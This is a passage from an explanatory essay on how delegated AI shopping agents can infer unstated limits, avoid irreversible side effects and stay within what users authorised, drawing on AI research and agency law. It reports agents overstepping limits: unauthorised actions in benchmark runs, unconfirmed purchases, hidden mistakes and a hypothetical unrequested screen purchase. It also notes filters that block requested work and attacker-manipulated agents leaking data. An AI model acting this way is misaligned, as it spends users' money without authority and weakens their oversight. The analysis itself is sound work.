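The toy train runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. In the apple room, the robot had no stated task. It saw two apples in a basket near some trees, inferred that Alice had been harvesting apples, and continued the harvest. In the battery room, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two original batteries was gone. Both penalty methods treated using the last battery as damage. The new algorithm inferred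 that Alice wanted the train running and delivered the battery. It also concluded that she disliked having batteries around, because that dislike would have left almost the same evidence.

Shah and colleagues doubt that the apple result is always desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it inferred instead of the one Alice gave it. An agent looking for unstated limits needs to infer only what to avoid.

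In the far-away room, the vase stood on the robot's route but far from Alice's. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave broken vases a weight close to zero and walked through the vase. The researchers then stopped telling the robot where Alice had started and had it treat every starting point as equally likely. The robot now avoided the vase, because a careless Alice would have broken it from some of those points, though the real Alice may never have started from any of them.

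A purchase ledger has the same limitation. If the usual supplier has always stocked what the office needed, the ledger will contain no marketplace orders whether or not the office forbids them. In that case, the ledger provides no evidence about offer B, just as in inverse reward design a request provides no evidence about a feature its author never pictured.

The robot also needs a rough idea of how long Alice has been acting. When it assumed too short a time, it stayed unsure about most of what she wanted. When it assumed too long a time, it still worked out what to avoid but did worse with the apples, because picking only two in 100 steps suggested that she didn't want them very much.

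These rooms were tiny, and the researchers supplied both the features and the rules of movement. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced both with learned models that simulate backwards from the observed state. On simulated robots, the new version performed fairly well given a handful of states, and in some cases imitated a skill from just one. The paper concludes that such evidence cannot completely replace being told what the task is.

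### Inferring a ban from what people never did

A ledger is richer than a snapshot because it lists a series of choices. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method for extracting limits from such a series. It starts from a model of what someone with a known goal would do if nothing were forbidden. In that model, better paths are exponentially more likely:

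P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted paths. A ban removes paths from the sum, so Z shrinks and each remaining path becomes more probable. The ban that best explains the record is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of expected behaviour without ruling out anything people did.

Suppose a marketplace seller had the lowest price for 30 of the office's last 40 orders, and the office never bought from one. A price-minded buyer would have done so often, so this is strong evidence of a ban. If marketplace sellers had been cheapest only once, avoiding them would be almost no evidence, and the method would not infer a ban. Scobee and Sastry saw this on a nine-by-nine grid, where the algorithm never identified a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was on the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move anyway.

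The method could easily infer too many bans, because banning everything nobody has done yet fits any record best. An agent that accepted such a ban could never buy the office its first projector. To limit this, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lax stopping rule, their algorithm still inferred many bans that didn't exist. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor, it detected the obstacle but also marked three clear squares as off limits.

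The agent also needs to know what people were trying to achieve. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behaviour, so these methods generally assume a known goal and look for the smallest set of constraints. The ledger shows what the office ordered but not how much each buyer cared about speed or quality.

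Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method uses many demonstrations by people who have different goals but share the same limits, such as drivers who take different routes but all keep their distance. Each demonstration becomes a point whose coordinates are totals of features such as speed and crashes. If every limit caps a weighted sum of these totals, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe, so the method can treat the whole region enclosed by the points as safe. No behaviour outside that region can be assumed safe, because for each one, some set of limits would fit all the demonstrations and still forbid it.

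In a driving simulator, the method learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then drove straight through it without breaking the limits. It needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well, and when it found no plan inside the trusted region, it stopped before the junction. Methods that learned a penalty instead of a limit usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances, especially on a new task. Lindner and colleagues think the penalty was probably the wrong size for the new reward.

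In the projector example, this caution can lead the agent to buy the wrong offer. Suppose every past order cost less than $700, came from the usual supplier and was returnable, and some took as long to arrive as offer C would. Offer A falls outside the region because of its price, and B because of its seller and return terms. The agent would buy C, and the office would have no projector on Thursday. The guarantee does not prevent this because it covers only limits that all the past orders shared, and the Thursday deadline is new.

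### A limit or a habit

A manager who may not spend more than $700 and a manager who has never wanted to can leave identical ledgers. Say that 20 past purchases all cost less than $700, and that before opening the ledger the agent thought a cap at $700 was as likely as not. With a cap, such a ledger is certain. Without one, it depends on how often an uncapped buyer would go over $700. If the answer is one time in ten, the probability of 20 purchases in a row below that price is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and Bayes' rule gives

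P(cap | 20 purchases) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89

If an uncapped buyer would go over only one time in fifty, the probability of the same run is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, and the posterior is only 0.60. The agent would need about 104 purchases, not 20, to reach 0.89. If an uncapped buyer would have had no reason to spend that much, the posterior stays at 0.5 no matter how many purchases the ledger contains.

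An agent inferring a spending cap from an office's past purchases has to consider what the office was buying. Twenty laptops under $700 are good evidence of a cap because many laptops cost more, but 20 keyboards under $700 are almost no evidence, since keyboards rarely cost that much anyway.

A single refusal can be stronger evidence of a spending cap than years of routine orders. Suppose the office once needed a monitor and bought one for $690, although four out of five buyers without a cap would have chosen a much better $750 model. That choice raises the probability of a cap from 0.5 to 0.83. It would take about 80 routine purchases under the cap to raise it as much, if buyers without a cap would exceed that amount one time in fifty. Ledgers rarely record what an office turned down, so old quotes and email threads may be more useful.

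Even a refusal doesn't show whether a manager has a fixed spending cap or is just thrifty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a constraint and a penalty can explain the same avoidance but lead to different behavior in a new environment. A thrifty manager who passed over the $750 monitor might gladly pay $1,450 to save a client presentation, but a manager with a cap could not. The ledger is least useful when the stakes are unusually high, which is also when the agent most needs to know whether the cap is real.

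Even when the limit is certain, an agent may be unable to tell from past choices how much the user would value an exception. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of someone who is allowed to choose one of two actions at most three-quarters of the time, and does so exactly that often. Making that action more attractive would not change the person's behaviour, so an observer can't tell how attractive it is. Likewise, an office that always spends up to its cap might value an exception a little or a great deal.

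Some designers avoid the inference altogether. *MAESTRO* (2026), a system that adapts an app's screens to its user, doesn't count selecting an option as a preference. It records a hard requirement when the user writes something like "must" or "only", and treats ambiguous cases as soft. That seems sensible for choosing a cinema but riskier for offer B, because a saving of $910 could outweigh a soft rule against unknown sellers, and the sale is final.

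### What agents recover from a user's history

Unlike the grid-world methods, language models already know a lot about what people usually want. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, a paper at the 2026 EMNLP conference on language processing, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated that general knowledge from what models learn about a particular person. They built 5,000 test cases from 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. In each case, the model received three unlabelled demonstrations of a person's behaviour, then a vague instruction in a new room. The main experiments covered two kinds of preference, one about how to handle things or where to put them and the other about the order in which to do several jobs.

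The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-5.5, working from written logs of the demonstrations, named the right preference.

| Preference | With three demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and placing things | 92% | 82% |
| Order of jobs | 78% | 19% |
| Overall | 85% | 50% |

Common sense is nearly enough to guess where someone keeps the eggs, but not whether they tidy before cooking. An office's rule about returns may be like the location of the eggs, since many offices have such a rule, while a $700 cap is more like the tidying habit. Models that had to watch video did worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 58% of the preferences with demonstrations and 23% without them.

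Xu and colleagues also counted the steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each plan. For handling and placing, where the right plan averaged about 16 steps, GPT-5.5 was off by 6.1 steps when it planned straight from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first put the preference into words, and 0.14 when the researchers told it the preference. So most of the error came from working out what the person wanted. The result also suggests an easy precaution for delegated agents, which is to write down an inferred limit before acting on it. A manager can correct "this office doesn't buy final-sale items" much more easily than a pattern the agent never put into words.

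The experiment was easier than office work would be, because the households were simulated, people had defined the preferences in advance, and the model received the relevant demonstrations without having to search for them. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests the search. Its 6,962 tasks come with long histories in which relevant exchanges occur about once in 100 turns. In one example, a user who loves spicy food has recently had a wisdom tooth out. Current agents typically order a spicy dinner anyway, though they can recall the extraction if someone asks about it. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9 on the benchmark by itself and 81.9 when used in an agent that first searched for evidence and turned it into a plan.

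The office's ledger may not include any projectors, so the agent would have to apply a rule inferred from other purchases. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) devotes 29.3% of its test cases to such transfers and reports that no earlier benchmark in its comparison tested them.

More history doesn't always help. Saracay and colleagues gave shopping agents their users' past ratings and saw minimal gains. In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that history can even make an agent less likely to ask necessary questions. They gave agents a simulated phone with 3,051 past events and 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history identifies the restaurant, but only the user knows the time and the number of guests. With 50 relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable details right, up from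 35% with no history, and the full log added nothing. But the share of necessary questions it asked fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with the full log. The model often considered asking, then guessed instead or read too much into past behaviour.

### When the record misleads

A past choice may not reflect a current limit. A $700 cap may have lapsed with last year's budget, and an order may have been a one-off. *HABIT-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can infer habits, describes each habit by its default, where it applies, its exceptions, the period in which it holds and whether the user endorses it. A list of past transactions shows little more than the default. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record these qualifications. Each record states a claim about the user with its evidence, its scope and whether it still holds, so that an agent doesn't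 apply a partner's vegetarian diet to the user's own dinner. On a benchmark of deliveries and bookings, agents with these records performed more consistently than agents with the full history.

Agents seem to have more trouble judging where a preference applies than keeping up when it changes. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), saved notes helped an assistant keep up with a user's changing preferences but did not help it separate the user's work from their private life, and it applied preferences from one to the other. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), describes a more dangerous case, in which an agent gradually comes to treat a preference for fast checkout as permission to buy without confirmation. The survey adds that no current benchmark rewards an agent for declining to apply a preference that has lapsed.

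The record may not reflect the manager's own choices. A predecessor might have placed all 20 orders, or the ordering form might open on the usual supplier's page, in which case the ledger mostly shows that nobody changed the default. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling a place as the work of several people with different goals. Something they all avoided is then more likely to reflect a shared rule, while differences between them are more likely to be personal. An agent could apply this approach to a ledger that names the buyer on each order.

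Past mistakes are harder to handle because both constraint methods assume that the user's past choices never broke a limit. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one breach rules out a limit, and in Lindner and colleagues' method, one unsafe demonstration enlarges the region the agent treats as safe. If a user once ordered a $900 printer by accident, an agent using either method would conclude that there is no $700 cap.

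The agent can allow for error instead. Suppose an office with a cap still breaks it once in 100 purchases, and an office without one goes over $700 one time in ten. After twenty purchases below $700, the probability of a cap is now 0.87. If one of the 20 went over, the probability is 0.38 rather than zero, and a note that the office sent the printer back should raise it again. These estimates depend on the assumed error rate being accurate. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

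Finally, the evidence can be private. An agent can't connect dinner to a tooth extraction without reading about the extraction, and its actions can then reveal what it read. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked for lesser-known places in Iceland and suggested ones that were good for photography. From that answer, the researchers' tool recovered the user's interest in travel photography, although the agent never mentioned it. A similar leak could cost an office money, because a seller who watches an agent turn down every offer above $700 can guess the cap and price the next one at $699.

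## Irreversible actions and unwanted side effects

If neither the request nor the ledger shows whether the office accepts final sales, the agent can still disturb as little as possible and choose steps that someone can reverse. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas for avoiding side effects, which are changes an agent causes that are not part of its task. They hope an agent could then stay within limits it has never identified, because breaking a limit usually removes an option people will want later.

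### Degrees of irreversibility

If an order has a 30-day refund window, an agent can return it on day 29 for a little postage but may be unable to return it on day 31. Cancelling a booking can incur a fee. Once a bank transfer has settled, the money may come back only if the recipient agrees to return it. An agent can delete a message it sent, but anyone who read it still knows what it said. An office that loses its good reputation with a supplier can't restore it with a single action.

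Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure irreversibility by the cost of undoing an action. In their example, every step costs a shopping agent 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Undoing "add to cart" never costs more than 1. Undoing a placed order means getting back to a cart with the item in it, which costs at least 3 if the order hasn't shipped and at least 12 if it has. The cost can be higher in both cases because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart. An agent that knows only the minimum cost can therefore underestimate the risk. They suggest that an agent may need human approval when it has no acceptable upper bound on the cost.

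Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to put it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring an old copy of a file can erase what a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi also drafted reversibility ratings, on a five-level scale, for 536 tools that agents use. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the draft, and Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 tools harder to undo. An agent that relies on such ratings may therefore misjudge whether an action can be undone.

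### Relative reachability

The formal proposals all adjust the agent's reward for what its actions make possible or impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the adjusted reward as

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the agent compares its results with, such as the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the agent has departed from the baseline, and β sets how much weight that distance gets.

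The simplest choice of d measures whether the agent can still return to the baseline. This fails when the task itself requires something irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette incurs the full penalty with the first egg, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as a kitchen fire.

Relative reachability instead asks how much harder every other state has become to reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

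R(x; y) = γ^(number of steps from x to y)

where γ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y, falls with each extra step, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. If chance plays a part, R is the expected value under the best plan. The penalty is the average loss:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a box blocks the robot's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The robot can't restore the exact starting position on either route, so the simple penalty was the same for both and the robot took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route.

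The same penalty can compare offers A and B. Suppose the office has $2,000 left for equipment this month and may next want to spend $500, $1,000, $1,500 or $2,000 on something else. These four purchases stand in for "all states". The supplier refunds A in full within five days, and γ is 0.98 per day, so money five days away counts for 0.98⁵, or about 0.90.

| Next purchase | Buy nothing | A, returnable | B, final sale | A, after the refund window |
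|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| $1,500 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,000 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

B permanently rules out half of what the office might buy next, while A only delays some of it. If the supplier keeps 15% of the price when A is returned, A's penalty rises to about 0.30, but A is still the smaller commitment. It becomes the larger one when the refund window closes. Even before then, the office has to give up the projector to get its money back, so the right to return A is worth little if nobody would be willing to use it.

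The weight β determines what the agent buys. If a working projector on Thursday is worth $3,000, the agent buys B when β is below about $2,100, A when β is between $2,100 and $21,500, and nothing when β is higher. The range for A is wide here, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that the useful range can be very small. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. If the useful range is small, they can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

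### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the agent could expect under goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The agent's reward becomes

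R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, relative to what it could achieve after doing nothing. The weight λ serves the same purpose as β. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

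Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grids. An agent that could plan ahead kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person and left its off switch alone. It also rescued a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and didn't stop a pallet that was already moving toward someone. The original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests, though they expected it to pass if combined with their other design choices. The method worked with as few as five random auxiliary goals.

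Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason to care about lost options, which is that the user may want something else done in the same place afterwards. The agent receives a bonus for remaining able to do it:

bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ^(steps needed to finish task i from s). D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

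This version has a flaw. In a test set in a sushi restaurant, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a diner. Once the diner eats it, no later task can use it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers imagine a second agent that did nothing during the current task and has reached state s′. The bonus then depends on whichever agent would finish the future task later:

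Vᵢ(s, s′) = expected value of γ^max(steps from s, steps from s′)

The second agent can never use sushi that the diner has eaten, so the first agent gains nothing by saving it. When chance plays no part, this version gives the same incentives as relative reachability. The researchers also proved that, in that case, the bonus never gives the agent a reason to depart from the default.

The table shows the average number of unwanted actions per run. In the coin grids, boxes stand between the agent and the coins, and the quickest routes leave the boxes stuck.

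| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the grid with three coins. The estimated version ran on that grid but left about one box per run in a bad position.

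### Choosing a baseline

The sushi example shows that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent any change, including changes other people make. In an office, such an agent might cancel a colleague's order because the order would use up the equipment budget.

Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but can create another. In the conveyor-belt test, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. After the agent rescues the vase and collects its reward, it still incurs a penalty for every moment the vase stays whole, so it puts the vase back on the belt. An agent with this baseline might have the projector delivered, count the task as done and immediately return the projector for a refund.

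Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent then incurs only one penalty for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline when they revised their 2018 paper, but argued against it in 2020. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that signs up for a free trial to see a supplier's trade prices would have no incentive to cancel before the first payment.

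Returning the projector undoes the purpose of the task, whereas cancelling the trial cleans up after a step taken along the way. Lindner and colleagues argue that a good baseline would prevent the first and allow the second. They suggest using a causal model to distinguish them, but none of the baselines they reviewed makes this distinction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another candidate, which it credits to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, that compares the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. For the projector, that would mean comparing each offer with whatever the manager would have bought, which the agent doesn't know.

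### Larger worlds and working agents

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent had a single auxiliary goal, which it derived from random exploration. On four tasks, it caused about 28%, 39%, 63% and 75% as many side effects as the same learning method without a penalty. It also earned less reward on the task where the figure was 63%. When the researchers set the penalty's weight high enough, the agent stopped moving.

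Later work has tried to make the penalty more selective. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. The robot planner in *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one instead of using a separate penalty. When a block is in the way, the planner moves it to a free area rather than to a spot the next task needs.

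*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for language-model agents that looks for a way to undo each tool call before the agent makes it. A call scores close to 1 if another call reverses it exactly, less if undoing it involves a loss such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if it is irreversible. The filter blocks any call that scores below 0.80. In tests with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the model with the highest unfiltered airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in retail. Task scores don't measure how much harm the filter prevented, but they show that blocking actions that are hard to undo can also block what the customer asked for.

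Ordinary agents cause side effects even when they succeed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents took an unauthorised action in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was 38.8% on tasks with an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% on the rest, so many of these failures seem to come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. A general preference for reversible actions would not correct that misunderstanding.

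### Can caution replace knowledge of the limits?

Turner and colleagues argue that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, "even without knowing anything about it". Applying this argument to a delegated agent would require two assumptions. The first is that doing nothing is a safe baseline. The second is that breaking a user's limit reduces what the agent or the user can do later, and affects so many goals that even random ones will reveal the loss. An agent that stays close to the baseline would then respect the user's limits, or at least leave the user able to correct its mistakes.

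Doing nothing is often unsafe when there is a deadline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, where an agent that stops steering will crash. In the projector example, buying nothing has a penalty of zero but leaves the office without a projector on Thursday. Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline describes what happens by default, and that bad outcomes the agent didn't cause are not its side effects. That is reasonable for a robot passing through a restaurant but less convincing for an agent that has accepted a job, because the manager may have stopped looking for a projector. Waiting is also irreversible here, since even a full refund on Friday wouldn't make up for having no projector on Thursday. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by whether they can be rolled back, treats elapsed time as a sunk cost and leaves it out of the calculation.

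A penalty on change also discourages changes the user wants. In Lindner and colleagues' example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. To tell good effects from bad ones, the agent needs some information about what people value. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) get this information from human feedback. They also set a slack, which is how much worse the main task may go to avoid side effects. A manager who allowed $1,000 of slack would let the agent choose A over B. The slack is easier to set than β because it is in dollars, but the manager still has to provide it.

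The experiments with random goals give some support to the claim that broken limits show up as lost options. The claim fits vases and budgets better than rules about whom to deal with. If B were returnable on the same terms as A, its penalty would be 0.05 and A's would still be 0.07, so the agent would buy B from the unknown seller. The calculation does not account for the fact that the office may forbid such sellers, because a projector from a marketplace works as well as any other.

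Some limits forbid actions that look reversible to the agent. Suppose it asks a rival firm's equipment subsidiary for a quote, mentions the client presentation, then withdraws the request. The office has all its money and every offer is still open, but the rival knows about the client. The penalty misses this unless the agent's description of the world includes what other people know. Waghmare and Sufi handle disclosure with a separate rule. Once an agent has read any data, their system treats every later action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent, this rule would have paused the harmful action for approval in all 29 cases they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that distinguished only reading from writing. It would have caught the 11 extra cases only because it treats web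 browsing as a way for data to leak. The rule added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

A mistake that can be undone is less harmful only if the user learns of it in time, such as before a 30-day refund window closes. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of their requests with two matching records, using an action that could be undone. In one version of the test, 12 earlier agents went ahead, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs.

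Finally, small reversible steps can add up to a breach. Ten returnable orders of $480 come to $4,800, but if γ is 1, so that delays don't count, relative reachability gives them a total penalty of zero. Kang and colleagues' filter scores a sequence by its weakest step, so 20 bookings that each carry a 10% cancellation fee can score the same as one. If each of 50 actions has an independent 1% chance of being an irreversible mistake, the chance of at least one is about 39%. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) therefore sets a ceiling on the probability of an unsafe outcome over the whole task. An agent could likewise keep a running total of its spending, but it would need to know the office's budget to tell when that total is too high.

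## The difference between what a user would accept and what a user has authorised

Suppose the agent is ordering offer A when it notices that the supplier is selling a projection screen for $180, half price, until midnight. The manager has complained in old emails about the torn screen in the meeting room. The agent adds the screen to the order, and on Wednesday the manager is delighted.

The agent correctly predicted that the manager would accept a screen, but it had no authority to buy one, because the manager had asked for a projector and had done nothing to let the agent buy anything else. Requests, ledgers and penalties on side effects can all improve an agent's predictions, but correctly predicting that a user would accept an action does not authorise the agent to take it.

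An unauthorised purchase is objectionable even when it pleases everyone, because an agent that buys whenever it is 90% sure of pleasing the manager will get about one such purchase in ten wrong, and the manager pays for that one. Under the agency law doctrine of ratification, a principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase can adopt it afterwards, and it then counts as authorised. An agent that treats expected approval as approval takes that decision away from the principal.

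A user can also authorise something and dislike the result. If the manager writes "buy B" and the projector turns out to be dim, the manager made a poor choice, but the agent had authority to buy it.

An agent's ability to pay does not show that the user has authorised a purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent is still able to order the shirt because the user approved general access to the shop weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider, so the shop can check only that the access is still valid. Similarly, Operator could buy Fowler's eggs because the grocery services had a card on file. Nor can the agent infer what the manager has allowed from the $5,000 limit on the office card, which only determines what the bank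 will clear.

### Actual and implied authority

American courts often take their rules on authority from the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential but non-binding summary of the case law. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it to act. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a law school text, divides this into express authority, which covers what the principal directed, and implied authority, which covers whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

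The manager expressly authorised a replacement projector. Implied authority would cover paying the sales tax, giving the supplier the office's address, and probably buying a $12 cable needed to connect the projector to a laptop. It would not cover the new screen, because the projector works without it.

Section 2.02 of the Restatement explains when an agent's reading of its instructions is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instructions in context, including any circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. The test applies at the moment the agent decides how to act, so whether the principal is later pleased or unhappy with the result doesn't change what the agent had authority to do.

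Context can narrow an agent's authority as well as extend it, because an unstated limit applies if the agent has good reason to infer it. The words "get us a replacement" cover offer C, but the agent has seen the calendar, and a reasonable person who knew about Thursday's presentation would not think the manager wanted a projector on Friday. Buying C without asking is therefore probably outside the agent's authority.

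Even if the agent finds no sign of a limit, it still needs something in the manager's words or conduct that authorises the purchase.

An agent is less likely to have implied authority for an act with grave consequences. The comments on section 2.02 say a reasonable agent should assume that the principal has not authorised certain acts, such as giving away the principal's property or taking an incidental step with major legal effects of its own, like pledging that property as security for a debt. Open Casebook poses a similar case from the Restatement, in which a family authorises one member, Anne, to settle a lawsuit with a company that cuts timber on the family's land. Under the test, that authority alone probably does not let Anne transfer the land to the company, since people can settle a lawsuit without giving up the property, and relatives who were willing to lose it would surely have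 said so.

The argument from silence applies here too, but this time it gives the agent a reason not to act. A manager may not bother to mention a spending cap, but one who wants the agent to sign a three-year equipment lease will almost certainly say so. If one manager in 100 wants such a lease, and 95% of those would say so, the chance that a manager who hasn't mentioned a lease wants one is about 1 in 2,000.

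Fine print makes it harder to tell what an agent is authorised to accept. In another of the Restatement's cases, Pat, a photographer, lets Anne, a business manager, endorse and deposit cheques, and Anne understands that this is all she may do. One cheque has a line on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims against the payer. Anne's authority to deposit the cheque does not seem to include giving up Pat's claims. Yet in *Dye v. Tamko Building Products*, which the American Law Institute lists as citing section 2.02, roofers had bought and opened shingles with an arbitration clause printed on the packaging. The appeals court held that the clause bound the homeowners because the roofers' authority to buy the shingles included authority to accept the terms of purchase. By the same reasoning, an agent with authority to buy from the marketplace seller might well have authority to accept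 "final sale". So the agent should settle whether the manager has authorised that purchase before it reaches the checkout.

None of this automatically applies to software, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons and an AI system is not legally a person. Section 2.02 still describes well how a careful human assistant would read the manager's message.

### Two kinds of default

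Courts face the same problem when a contract leaves out a term. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner distinguished two ways to fill the gap. In one, the court supplies the term most parties would have chosen, so that parties don't have to write it down. For example, under American sales law, if a contract for goods omits the price, the court supplies a reasonable one.

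A court can also fill a gap in a contract with a term that at least one party won't like, which gives that party a reason to say in advance what it wants. Ayres and Gertner called this a penalty default. For example, if a contract omits the quantity, the court treats it as zero and enforces nothing, so the parties write the quantity down.

Their other main example is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, which kept the mill idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to foresee them. Ayres and Gertner argue that this rule encourages customers with unusually high stakes to reveal them, so that the carrier can take more care or charge more.

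A penalty default works best when it falls on the party who knows something the other doesn't. The manager knows the office's rules but hasn't seen the offers, while the agent has seen that offer B is a final sale. If final sales are allowed unless the manager forbids them, the manager has to raise the issue without knowing it exists. If they instead need the manager's approval, the agent has to mention the term, which takes one line. When nearly all users agree on something, such as paying the sales tax, it is better to let the agent proceed unless told otherwise, because asking would waste everyone's time.

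The analogy is weak in one respect. Penalty defaults work because people stand to lose money, but an agent loses nothing when it makes a purchase outside its authority. The pressure therefore has to fall on the company that builds the agent, through liability or lost customers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who attribute their worker's detour around the vase to an implied term, propose building AI systems that can work out which terms courts and shared norms would supply. That should help an agent judge what a user would accept and read its instructions as a reasonable person would. But a court hears both sides before it fills a gap, and its own powers don't depend on the answer, whereas an agent that fills a gap in the manager's request is deciding how much of the office's money it may spend.

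### Is everything else forbidden?

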